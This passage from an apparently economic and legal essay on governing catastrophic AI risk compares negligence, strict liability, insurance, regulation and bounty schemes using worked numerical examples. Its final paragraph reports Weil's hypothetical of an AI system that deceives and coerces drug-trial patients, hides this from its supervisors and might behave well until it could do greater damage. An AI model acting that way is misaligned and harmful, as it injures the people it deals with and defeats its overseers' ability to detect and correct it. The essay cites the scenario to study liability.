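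Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine how much care the firm took and how much would have been efficient. If a court cannot observe a precaution, negligence gives the firm no legal reason to take it. Watching a training run closely for odd behaviour may be one such precaution. Firms may also spend more than x* to reduce the risk that a court misjudges their care and wrongly finds them negligent.

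### How much of the activity it does

A firm also decides whether to do a risky activity and how much of it to do. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that the two rules affect this decision differently.

Suppose the firm carries out the activity z times and gains b(z) from it, with each repetition adding less than the last. Each repetition costs society x* in care and p(x*)H in expected harm, so the firm should stop when one more would gain it less than x* + p(x*)H. Under strict liability it does, because it pays both parts. Under negligence, a firm that takes this care every time pays only x*, so it repeats the activity too often, stopping only when one more repetition would gain it less than x*.

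The precaution in the example costs $2 billion a year and still leaves $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay for both would run the model only if it earned more than $7 billion a year. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would not owe damages for the remaining harm, so it would run the model if it earned more than $2 billion. If a model earned $4 billion and nobody but the developer gained from it, running it would leave society $3 billion a year worse off. Weil criticizes negligence on the same grounds, arguing that a court will ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger.

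Strict liability is ideal in the economic model only on the assumption that the firm receives the benefits of its activity as well as paying for the harm. Suppose customers and the wider public gain another $10 billion a year from the AI model, which the developer cannot charge for. Strict liability would then make the developer abandon an AI model that is worth having.

Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the market gives the maker some reason to be careful even without liability. Strangers harmed by the product have no such influence. In Shavell's model of competing firms, strict liability raises the product's price by the expected harm to strangers, so people buy less of it, whereas negligence leaves that harm out of the price. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, which strengthens the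 case for strict liability.

Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too. A hospital that expects full compensation for any cyberattack has less reason to update its software. Courts can deny or reduce the claims of careless victims, but Shavell finds that no rule based only on how careful each side was leads both to choose the right level of activity. Strict liability is better when restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. This is clearly the case for an engineered pandemic, which ordinary people can do little to avoid, but it is less clear for attacks on badly defended computers.

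### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

So far the developer could pay for whatever harm it did. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000, in his example, will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, since he cannot lose more than he has. A firm with assets A, smaller than H, therefore minimises

x + p(x)A

rather than x + p(x)H. The probability of an accident is the same, but the firm counts only part of the harm. A firm with few enough assets will take no care at all.

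If the developer in the example has $100 billion of assets, an accident costs it $100 billion, and the victims bear the other $900 billion. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of that loss by half a percentage point, which is worth $0.5 billion a year to the developer. The precaution costs $2 billion, so the developer declines it, although it would save society $5 billion. Strict liability would change the decision only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose, because half a percent of $400 billion is $2 billion.

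Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes the required care isn't liable, while under strict liability the same care only makes a payment less likely. In the example, the precaution removes the whole 1 percent chance of having to pay rather than half of it, so assets of $200 billion are enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm.

| Assets a court could collect | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With it, under strict liability | With it, under negligence | Developer's choice |
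|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Declines under both rules |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | Takes it only under negligence |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | Takes it under both rules |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion | Takes it under both rules |

Negligence has an advantage only if courts recognise that a careful developer would have taken this precaution, which is a lot to assume while the technology's safety practices are still developing. If courts would not recognise this, the developer owes nothing whether or not it takes the precaution, so it has no legal reason to spend the $2 billion.

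Shavell's result also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, victims cannot collect what the firm has already spent on it, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm facing bankruptcy. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. Here, the effect is tiny, lowering the strict-liability threshold from $400 billion to about $398 billion.

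A shortage of assets also distorts a firm's choice of activities. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, only because it can't lose more than it owns. The AI developer with $100 billion expects to pay $1 billion a year if it skips the precaution. It will run any model that earns more than that, even though the expected harm to everyone else is close to $10 billion.

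The assets relevant to liability are those a court could collect after an accident. A company's market value is a poor guide to them, since much of it may depend on future profits that a catastrophe would wipe out. Secured lenders may also have a claim on the company's property ahead of the victims. Firms can arrange their borrowing and corporate structure to reduce what victims could collect, and studies of hazardous industries have examined whether they do.

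### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the developer cares only about average profit. A developer that disliked risk might pay more than $0.5 billion to avoid a small chance of ruin, and its managers would also fear for their jobs, their reputations and perhaps their lives. In the AXRP interview, Weil made this point about the extreme case, in which someone who destroys the world also dies but gives that loss far less weight than the law should make him give it. But managers who expect to leave within a few years may give a 1 percent yearly risk less weight than the company's owners would.

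It also assumes a single possible harm of fixed size, a single precaution that the developer either takes or does not, and courts that work perfectly and cost nothing. Shavell's 1980 comparison of the two rules makes similar assumptions about legal costs and attitudes to risk, and sets aside who ought to bear losses as a matter of fairness.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the odds. There are no accident statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened, and developers disagree with their critics about the risk. Suppose the managers believe that the chance of disaster is a tenth of the true figure, and think the precaution would cut it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Even if their company had a trillion dollars to lose, they would value the precaution at $0.5 billion a year and decline it. Making developers richer or better insured would not correct this error.

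### Multiplying damages when injurers escape liability

A firm may also take too little care because it expects to get away with the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should then increase the damages. If q is the chance that a court will hold the firm liable for harm it has caused, total damages should be

H / q

Suppose a developer's AI agents cause $10 million of harm, and victims can trace such harm to the developer one time in four. Ordinary damages would cost the developer only $2.5 million on average. Damages of $40 million, of which $30 million are punitive, would raise the average to $10 million, giving the developer the right incentive to take care.

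On this theory, punitive damages ordinarily make sense only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell allow an exception to take away what people gain from malicious acts. Weil told AXRP that American courts must normally find malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and that the Constitution restricts how large these can be relative to compensation. Calandrillo (2010) objects to both restrictions on economic grounds and describes the constitutional limit as a ceiling of ten times compensatory damages. With that ceiling, total damages can reach eleven times the harm, which is enough to make expected damages equal the harm only if the firm has at least a 9 percent chance of being held liable. The chance could be lower for AI harms that victims rarely trace to their source.

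Polinsky and Shavell are also sceptical of using punitive damages to punish companies, as opposed to deterring them. Shareholders and customers usually bear the cost, and the employees who behaved badly may lose nothing.

The multiplier adds no incentive to take precautions once ordinary damages would already bankrupt the firm. Suppose the developer with $100 billion has an even chance of escaping liability for the trillion-dollar harm. The formula doubles the damages to $2 trillion, but the developer loses $100 billion either way. Its expected saving from the precaution is now only $0.25 billion a year, however large the multiplier.

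If the harm is no greater than the developer's assets, the multiplier works until the increased award exceeds those assets. For a harm of $60 billion, the formula would call for $120 billion, but victims could collect only $100 billion. The developer would therefore expect to pay $50 billion per accident, which is less than the harm but more than the $30 billion it would expect to pay without a multiplier.

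Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that scholars have often used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose separating the injurer who escapes from the injurer who cannot pay. The distinction is useful for AI because the remedies differ. Larger awards can make up for missed cases of ordinary fraud or hacking, but a catastrophe requires someone to put up more money, or a payment due before the catastrophe happens, such as Weil's proposed charge for near misses.

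### Putting more money at stake

The simplest way to ensure that firms have more money available to cover harm is to forbid them to operate without enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this can improve decisions about risk but may keep out firms that ought to operate. His 1986 article describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. Anyone willing to pay that $100,000 should be free to run the plant, but requiring $2 million of assets would exclude many people who would pay it.

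The gap is much wider for the hypothetical developer. Its expected harm with the precaution is $5 billion a year, but the rule would have to require it to hold $400 billion in assets. Such a rule would limit frontier development to a few of the largest technology groups. The public already worries about the concentration of power in AI and might not consider this an improvement.

Compulsory insurance avoids this difficulty because a firm only has to afford the premium. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that can't pay for the harm has little reason to buy cover. If the developer with $100 billion bought a policy for the full trillion, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk will never buy such a policy voluntarily, even at a fair price.

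If the law required full insurance and the insurer could see whether the developer took the precaution, the result would be as good as if the developer could pay for all the harm itself. A fair annual premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would spend $2 billion on the precaution to get the lower premium. It would also abandon any model that earned less than the $7 billion total.

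The effect of full insurance depends on how well the insurer can check the developer's precautions. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, full insurance makes matters worse, because the developer no longer has even its own $100 billion at risk. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. It may cut back on safety inspections and staff training if neither affects the premium, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $200 million at risk. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer had run a set of safety tests, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were any good.

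The other obstacle is size, because the developer would need $300 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion to make the precaution worthwhile. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that, as he understood it, the largest policies tended to be around $10 billion. A policy of that size would add only $50 million a year to the developer's saving from the precaution, even with perfect monitoring. Insurers might offer more if the law created the demand, but thirty times as much is not a safe assumption.

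Shavell also considers banning insurance because it can weaken care. The Soviet Union did so, apparently because it feared that insured people would be careless. A ban may well increase care by a firm that would otherwise have bought a policy from an insurer unable to monitor it, but it can also deter people from useful activities. It does not increase what victims can collect, and it does not help with a developer that would not have bought much insurance anyway.

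A court or legislature can instead extend liability to a richer party. Employers are already liable for harm their employees cause in their work, and courts occasionally make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes. If a parent with more than $400 billion of collectable assets were liable for the developer's harm, the precaution would be worth its cost to the parent. Shavell adds that the other party must have its own assets at stake and be able to control what the injurer does. A parent that appoints the developer's board can insist on the precaution, whereas a cloud company that rents computers to the developer, or an investor with a small stake, may have plenty of money but little control.

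Whether lenders should be liable is a harder question. A bank that may have to pay for a borrower's accidents will want to inspect the borrower, which is useful. But it will also charge more interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose and can make it less careful. One alternative is to pay accident victims before secured lenders when a firm goes bankrupt. Lenders would then have to consider the risk of accidents when deciding how much to lend, although this would also make borrowing more expensive for careful firms.

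Criminal penalties can deter people whom damages can't, because a manager who is indifferent to a judgment exceeding the company's assets may still fear prison. Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies but notes that criminal punishment is costly for society to impose.

None of these measures guarantees victims full compensation. The state can arrange that separately, through a public fund or compulsory insurance for potential victims. A fund could pay people after an AI catastrophe even if the developer was bankrupt, but it would not make the developer more careful unless its contributions depended on the risk it created.

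### Choosing between liability and regulation

A regulator could order the developer to take the $2 billion precaution without finding anyone able to pay $400 billion. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether regulation is better than liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

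Liability lets the firm choose its precautions, so it works well when the firm understands the risk better than the government does. Frontier developers know far more about their own models than the government does. Weil told AXRP that the main advantage of liability is that the government need not know which steps would make a model safe. He also said that even the leading companies do not know how to build safe systems. Developers' advantage in knowledge is therefore greatest for routine decisions, such as how to filter dangerous requests, and smallest for estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe. A regulator that saw confidential test results from every developer might understand the risks they share better than any single developer does.

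Developers' limited **ability to pay** favours regulation for the largest harms, for the reasons already given. It is a weak argument against liability for an AI agent that does $50 million of damage to a company's computers, because a large developer can pay that amount and knows that it can.

Van der Merwe and colleagues list several reasons why an AI developer might escape liability. The harm may be spread across many victims or jurisdictions, and some harms, such as election interference, are not injuries that anyone can sue over. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and the developer may have released many more models by then.

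Investigators would examine a catastrophe thoroughly, so its victims would be more likely to learn what had happened than victims of an ordinary online theft. But if a terrorist had run a freely available model on his own computers, investigators might never find out which model he used. On balance, this consideration also favours regulation, though less strongly than ability to pay does.

**Administrative cost.** Courts spend money on a case only after someone has been hurt, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless firms alike. Liability is therefore usually cheaper when accidents are rare and firms are numerous. But there are few frontier developers, and the harm is very large. If an agency costing $500 million a year could reliably get developers to take the precaution in the example, society would still have a net gain of $2.5 billion a year. Bad rules may cost more than the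 agency itself, since they could delay useful models or require precautions that do not work.

Three of the four considerations therefore lean towards regulation when the harm would be catastrophic, while the fourth, knowledge, leans partly towards liability. In the working-paper version of the same article, Shavell (1983) divided older risks in a similar way. He concluded that liability should mainly control the activities that lead to typical torts, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects.

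Under regulation alone, a developer that follows every rule does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may release too many models, much as a careful firm does under negligence. This is a reason to keep liability alongside regulation, at least for harms that the developer can pay for. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that the regulator knows too little about each firm's risk and that injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, neither system alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

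Schwartzstein and Shleifer give the main economic argument against that combination. They assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes about which firms need to take precautions. A firm that fears having to pay damages by mistake may give up an activity that benefits other people more than it benefits the firm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that letting regulation displace lawsuits may be efficient when the activity's benefits to society exceed the harm expected if the firm takes too few precautions. In the example, that harm is $10 billion a year, and a widely used model might well be worth more than that to society.

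The argument gives some support to developers who want protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules. It gives much less support to a bill such as Illinois SB 3444, because a developer can publish a safety report without taking the $2 billion precaution.

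## Economic models of bounties

The hypothetical developer with $100 billion of assets declined a $2 billion precaution because, under strict liability, it would save only $0.5 billion a year in expected damages. Suppose the law also fines any developer that runs such a model without the precaution. The developer will comply if the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the detection probability, is at least $1.5 billion a year. A $10 billion fine is therefore enough only if the detection probability is at least 15 percent. The expected fine is $1 billion at a detection probability of 10 percent, which is too low, and $5 billion at 50 percent.

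This developer can pay a $10 billion fine, though it could never pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The difficulty is detecting the breach, and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether to pay private individuals to do this.

### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private individuals and firms enforce the law. An enforcer would investigate a violation, bring the case and keep the whole fine if he won, but pay the defendant's legal costs if he lost. They argued for this partly because it would reduce bribery. A salaried inspector who discovers a violation carrying a $10 billion fine gains little by reporting it, so the developer can easily offer him more to keep quiet. An enforcer entitled to the whole fine would want at least $10 billion for his silence, so the developer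 would save nothing by paying him.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private enforcers would pursue violations too often. Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm. A public authority could set the fine at $1 million and catch every offender, or set it at $10 million and catch one in ten. Both policies equally deter offenders who care only about the average cost, but the second saves money on enforcement because it needs far fewer inspectors.

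Private enforcers respond in the opposite way. A $10 million prize attracts more of them, and they keep entering until the average cost of a conviction also reaches $10 million. Each conviction then costs society ten times the harm the offence caused. Each enforcer ignores the fact that his efforts leave fewer offenders for the rest, just as fishermen on a lake that nobody owns ignore the effect of their catch on others.

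Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public authority, and acknowledged that a real one might do worse. They also considered ways to restrain private enforcers. Giving one firm a monopoly would help, because a monopolist realises that deterring offenders reduces its income. A tax on the enforcer's winnings would also help, but it would bring back bribery. If an enforcer keeps only $4 million of a $10 million fine, the enforcer and the offender gain from a secret settlement of $7 million.

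### When the harm is very large

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers may also enforce the law too little. In his model, people break a rule when their gain from doing so exceeds the expected fine, and no fine can exceed a violator's wealth. If a violation does enormous harm, the state should deter nearly everyone, even at great expense. But private enforcers earn their revenue from fines, and people who obey the rule pay none, so a private enforcer who deterred nearly everyone would go out of business.

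He illustrates this with a case in which the gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between nothing and the violator's whole wealth, and catching every violator would cost a quarter of society's wealth. If public and private enforcement are equally cheap, his formulas give the following shares of potential violators deterred:

| Harm from a violation, relative to the violator's wealth | Ideal public enforcement | Competing private enforcers | One private enforcer |
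|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1.25 times or more | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

Competing enforcers enforce too much in the top row, as Landes and Posner predicted. Their enforcement never exceeds 75 percent, because at that level the fines from the remaining violators only just cover the cost of catching them. Polinsky concludes that public enforcement is better when the harm is large enough, even if it costs much more.

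An AI catastrophe would do far more harm than its developer could pay for, so the bottom row applies. There are also very few frontier developers. If all of them obeyed the rule, professional hunters would earn nothing and find other work, and breaking the rule would become safer again. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on monitors paid by the number of detections, strengthens Polinsky's argument that hunters may hold back because deterrence cuts their revenue. Employees, by contrast, are already inside the company and don't depend on bounties for a living, so they could still notice a breach after a long period without one.

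### Separating the bounty from the fine

Under the Becker-Stigler proposal, a single sum has to both deter violators and pay enforcers. The state can instead set a high fine to deter violators and a separate bounty to attract the right number of enforcers. Polinsky finds that if private enforcement is cheaper than public enforcement and enforcers compete, some bounty will produce the ideal level of enforcement or come very close. If there is only one enforcer, there may be no such bounty. In his example, no bounty would persuade a monopolist to catch more than half of violators. This is a reason to let anyone with evidence claim the bounty rather than hire one contractor to watch the industry.

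Setting the bounty and the fine at different amounts creates its own problems. If the bounty is smaller than the fine, the enforcer and the violator can both gain from a private deal. If the bounty is larger, people have a reason to invent offences.

In Hanson's fine-insured bounty system, the state sets the fine and the bounty separately for each offence, and only the first hunter to convince a court receives the bounty. In *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson suggests that everyone's compulsory insurance should cover perhaps the 99th percentile of possible fines, and that an insurer should be able to drop a client only at a fixed renewal date. Insurers and clients would negotiate all other terms, so a cautious client might accept close monitoring in return for a low premium, while another might pay more for privacy.

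In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine at the social harm of the offence divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. Skipping the precaution in the example adds $5 billion of expected harm a year. If the chance of catching it is 50 percent, the fine is $10 billion before enforcement costs. The bounty only has to be large enough to bring forward someone with evidence. A bounty of $100 million, or 1 percent of the fine, would tempt most employees.

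Hanson expects hunters to compete until their average costs are close to the bounty. If the bounty were nearly as large as the fine, most of the social cost of the offence would therefore come from chasing offenders, and he thinks legalising the conduct might then be better. He considers cases in which the fine is more than three times the bounty.

But Hanson warns, in his original proposal on Overcoming Bias, that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can encourage crime. If the fine were $10 billion and the bounty $12 billion, a developer could break the rule deliberately, have a friend report it and share the $2 billion profit. If the fine greatly exceeds the bounty and any compensation for victims, the government makes money from each violation and may prefer rules that people break. Hanson thinks modern governments can manage this second danger by separating the officials who set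 fines from those who spend the revenue.

### The version for AI

Extinction Bounties would apply the scheme to a few kinds of research that its author thinks could end civilisation, including the training of new frontier models. The fine would be for doing the research itself. Anyone in the world could earn the bounty by supplying evidence that led to a conviction. The paper limits the scheme to these cases on the grounds that such strong enforcement would be excessive for everyday offences, where warnings and official discretion are useful.

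A fine for research is a much stronger measure than a fine for skipping a precaution. In the example, running a model with the precaution costs society $7 billion a year, including the remaining expected harm. If the model is worth $14 billion a year to its developer and the public together, a ban loses $7 billion a year in net benefit. A ban makes sense only if the danger is far greater than the example assumes, which the site's author believes it is.

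The AI version differs from Hanson's in other ways. According to Extinction Bounties, it would pay the informant close to 100 percent of the fine. This makes secret deals less attractive but brings back the excessive enforcement that worried Landes and Posner. The AI version also leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory. Extinction Bounties proposes prison for offenders who cannot pay even after selling everything they own.

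Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers would do much of the monitoring. They would vet clients, demand activity logs and raise premiums for anyone who refuses to share them. It cites aviation underwriters, who refuse to cover airlines with poor maintenance or training.

If an insurer covers the $10 billion fine and the detection probability is 50 percent, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year for a developer that skips the precaution and almost nothing for one that takes it. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the developer takes the precaution. The policy would be about as large as the biggest ones Weil knew of in 2024, which is much more realistic than the $300 billion of extra cover that liability would require. As with liability insurance, though, the insurer has to be able to observe the precaution.

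### Why insiders matter

Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* argues that large conspiracies are fragile because each additional member might betray the rest. Suppose 200 employees know that the developer has skipped the precaution, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of successfully reporting it during the year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. The detection probability is therefore about 87 percent, so the $10 billion fine costs the developer $8.7 billion on average, and the developer takes the precaution.

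However, colleagues rarely decide independently whether to report. They hear the same legal advice, they may own shares that a scandal would make worthless, and they notice what happens to the first person who complains. The table keeps each employee's average chance of reporting at 1 percent but varies the correlation between employees' decisions, or the number of employees who know.

| Assumption | Detection probability | Expected fine | Takes the precaution? |
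|---|---|---|---|
| 200 employees know and decide independently | 87% | $8.7 billion | Yes |
| Even chance of a culture in which nobody reports; otherwise each has a 2% chance | 49% | $4.9 billion | Yes |
| 90% chance of a culture in which nobody reports; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 10% | $1.0 billion | No |
| All 200 act as one | 1% | $0.1 billion | No |
| Only 15 employees know, and they decide independently | 14% | $1.4 billion | No |

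A company can make the fine ineffective without perfect loyalty, either by creating a culture in which reporting is unthinkable or by restricting the relevant facts to a small team. A bounty helps most when it makes such a culture less likely. Raising the reward for employees who were already fairly willing to report achieves less, because in a company of 200 one of them would probably have come forward anyway.

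### How large should the fine be?

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts by valuing the lives at risk at $10 million each, which is within the range that US agencies use to assess safety measures. With 8.2 billion people alive, an activity with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has an expected harm of $82 billion, not counting future generations.

The arithmetic is correct, but the page quotes Hanson's formula and then does not divide by the detection probability. At 50 percent detection the fine should be $164 billion, which is more than the developer in the example owns. The result also depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If it were one in 100,000, the fine before dividing by the detection probability would be $820 billion, and no court could tell from a training run which estimate was right.

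The paper agrees that such fines are too large to be credible. It argues that much smaller ones would be enough, because a talented young researcher has many other well-paid careers and would hardly choose one in which a bounty hunter could take $1 million from him in his first weeks. This reasoning is sound for a ban, since the expected fine only has to exceed the violator's gain, which may be far less than the harm he risks causing. In the example, any fine above $1.5 billion divided by the probability of detection is enough, so an $82 billion fine would work even if that probability were only 2 percent.

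A single $1 million fine would not deter the company, though, since that would take 1,500 fines a year. The company could also promise to pay its employees' fines. The proposal therefore allows a new fine as soon as the last one has been paid. At $1 million per person per day, a company with 200 people on the project could owe $73 billion a year, but only if bounty hunters can prove the breach repeatedly.

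Under Hanson's formula, a developer whose project is worth more than the harm it risks can pay the fine and proceed. A fine based on the violator's gain is designed to stop everyone, so it removes that choice. This is an important drawback because the legislature must then judge correctly what to forbid.

### False and manufactured cases

Large bounties may attract people with weak or invented evidence. To deter them, Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* relies mainly on paying hunters only after a conviction. Making unsuccessful hunters pay the defendant's costs, as Becker and Stigler proposed, would deter more of them, but would do little to deter those with no money. Landes and Posner expected true accusations to be easier to prove than false ones. That is plausible if the offence is training a model above a certain size, because large training runs leave extensive records, but less so if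 the court has to decide whether a safety test was good enough.

Insurance makes the problem worse. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that insurance money attracts opportunistic outsiders, and that the deductibles and compulsory precautions insurers use to control their customers do not deter these outsiders. Settling a doubtful claim may also be cheaper for an insurer than fighting it. The paper proposes qui tam suits against the opportunists, which would create a bounty for exposing false claims.

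A hunter could also cause a real violation, as when an engineer disables the precaution and then reports that it was off. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* describes a "mole" who joins a banned project to expose it, and suggests that reputational damage would discourage this. But someone who has earned $100 million may not care about his reputation with employers. A better safeguard is to deny the award to anyone who planned or caused the breach, much as the entrapment defence protects people whom the police have induced to commit a crime.

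The developer might claim the bounty on itself. Landes and Posner imagine a thief who steals $10 at a time, with a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 punishment. If he can always turn himself in and collect the reward just before an enforcer catches him, he loses only the $10 he has to give back. His expected punishment per theft falls from $10 to 10 cents.

Extinction Bounties considers it useful to let offenders collect bounties on their own offences, because this encourages members of a criminal group to turn on one another. But if a company can collect the whole fine through a friendly informant, the fine deters nothing. Hanson would pay no bounty when offenders quickly turn themselves in, and would reduce their fine instead. Landes and Posner warn that an offender can get around such a rule by hiring someone else to report him. A small bounty limits how much of the fine an offender can recover.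 A developer that secretly collected a $100 million bounty would recover only 1 percent of its $10 billion fine.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Hanson suggests a bounty that rises with the time since the crime, so that the state pays little for easy cases and more for difficult ones. This may tempt a hunter who already has the evidence to withhold it. Repeat fines create the same temptation, because each day he waits adds to the amount he can claim. Delay is dangerous when the offence creates a continuing risk. In the example, each day without the precaution adds almost $14 million of expected harm.

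A bounty that rises over time gives informants a reason to wait, and the usual answer is that competition to report first will discourage them. Suppose the bounty will rise from $100 million to $150 million in a year. An employee who cares only about his expected payout will wait unless he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that someone else will report during that year. If 199 colleagues know the secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, his chance of losing the bounty is about 86 percent, so he reports at once. With only 19 colleagues, it is about 17 percent, so he waits. A rising bounty is therefore a poor choice for secrets known to a small team, unless the law reduces the award for informants who delay.

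### Buying silence

*The Catches* gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the bounty hunter would receive $10 million. If the laboratory offers him $15 million to say nothing, both are better off. The temptation is much greater when the fine is $10 billion and the bounty is $100 million.

Landes and Posner note that blackmail punishes the violator, because he has to pay the blackmailer. That may be some consolation to the public after an ordinary past offence, but not when the danger is continuing, because the developer pays and carries on without taking the precaution.

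Hanson lists several obstacles to such deals. The developer can't be sure that no one else has the same evidence, or that the blackmailer won't return for more money. The blackmailer may also be bluffing or recording the conversation. Buying silence also costs more when more people know. If each of 200 employees wanted $100 million, silence would cost $20 billion, twice the fine. If only 14 people knew, it would cost $1.4 billion, slightly less than the precaution's net cost of $1.5 billion.

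To prevent these deals, Hanson would ban most contact between hunters and insurers when the fine is much larger than the bounty. But a hunter who saw a violation coming could then no longer sell the insurer a warning. Insurers might also be tempted to sell evidence themselves. *The Forward* includes a story in which an insurance company buys evidence against a reckless firm and, after the firm has gone bankrupt, sells it to the founder for much more. *The Forward* uses the story to show how well insurers would watch their clients, but in it the public never receives the evidence.

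### Candour inside the company

Extinction Bounties predicts that AI laboratories would become places of "extreme scrutiny and suspicion", where any colleague or intern might be collecting evidence, and presents this as an advantage. But engineers need to tell one another when something looks dangerous, and under this system any frank message could be worth $100 million to the person who received it. Managers would have reason to discourage such messages and to tell fewer people about problems. If the number of employees who knew about a problem fell from 200 to 15, the probability of detection could fall below the 15 percent needed for the $10 billion fine to work.

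The law can reduce this danger without abolishing the bounty. Hanson's lower fine for quick self-reporting gives a company a reason to hear about problems early. A statute could also require developers to keep safety records and punish those that don't, so that staying silent about problems would no longer be the safe choice. Some loss of trust still seems unavoidable, at careful companies as well as reckless ones.

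### Insurance for fines, and moving abroad

Insuring fines may conflict with existing law. Courts and legislatures often refuse to let people insure themselves against punishment for deliberate wrongdoing, reasoning that the punishment would lose its force. California's Insurance Code, for example, bars insurers from paying for losses caused by a policyholder's wilful act. Hanson's system would need a statute permitting such cover. He argues that offenders would still face higher premiums and stricter supervision, but that holds only if the insurer can tell good clients from bad.

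This obstacle is less serious for large AI developers than for the ordinary citizens in Hanson's scheme. A company with $100 billion can pay a $10 billion fine without insurance, and a bounty would still give its employees a reason to report. However, no insurer would be monitoring the company.

Developers might also move to a country without bounties. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* favors a treaty, but argues that a coalition of rich countries, or even the United States alone, could work. American anti-corruption law already reaches some conduct abroad, and a similar statute could fine any developer that does business with Americans. This threat is credible for a company that needs American customers, and foreign employees could supply the evidence, but it is weak against a government project with no assets in the United States. The site claims that compulsory insurance would stop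 even state actors from escaping through sovereign immunity, but a government that rejects the system can decline to buy a policy.

### Rules too vague to enforce

Landes and Posner point out that laws usually forbid more than legislators intend, because nobody can draft a rule that anticipates every case. Public officials deal with this by ignoring harmless violations, but private bounty hunters would pursue them, since a harmless violation pays as well as a dangerous one. Making hunters pay the defendant's costs when they lose would not help, because in these cases the defendant has broken the rule as written.

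Suppose a law forbids training any model "more powerful" than those already in use. A bounty hunter could sue a university team whose small model predicted protein shapes better than any other, or a safety researcher who had built a dangerous model in isolation to study it. *The Catches* acknowledges that large fines for poorly defined violations could deter useful research, including work on AI safety. That concern is hard to reconcile with the author's preference for leaving the details of the offence slightly vague.

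It would be much easier to prove that a model exceeded a threshold based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law. But such a threshold would also catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and developers could design their training runs to stay just below it. Another solution, suggested by Landes and Posner, is to let an agency interpret the law before private enforcers can use it. The agency could publish exemptions for safety research and update the threshold as training methods improved. But an agency with the power to narrow the law could also protect a favoured company, and Hanson wanted bounty hunters to remove this kind of official discretion.

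## Proposals to make liability reach uninsurable AI risk

Liability depends on harm, so unlike a bounty it does not need a precise rule about which research is forbidden. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Some reformers would therefore make the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident that it can afford. Others would make more money available to cover each developer's liability, or release developers from some liability in return for private supervision.

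### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. He was still presenting this proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. The insurance requirement would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. On AXRP, Weil described a regulator that estimates the worst harm a model could do and sets the amount of cover accordingly. The developer could release the model only if it found an insurer willing to sell that cover at an affordable price. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would also let the developer self-insure if investors put up enough capital.

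Punitive damages would address the harm that no insurer will cover. Weil usually illustrates this with an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. The system clearly wasn't doing what its owners wanted, and they were lucky to find out from a single drug trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

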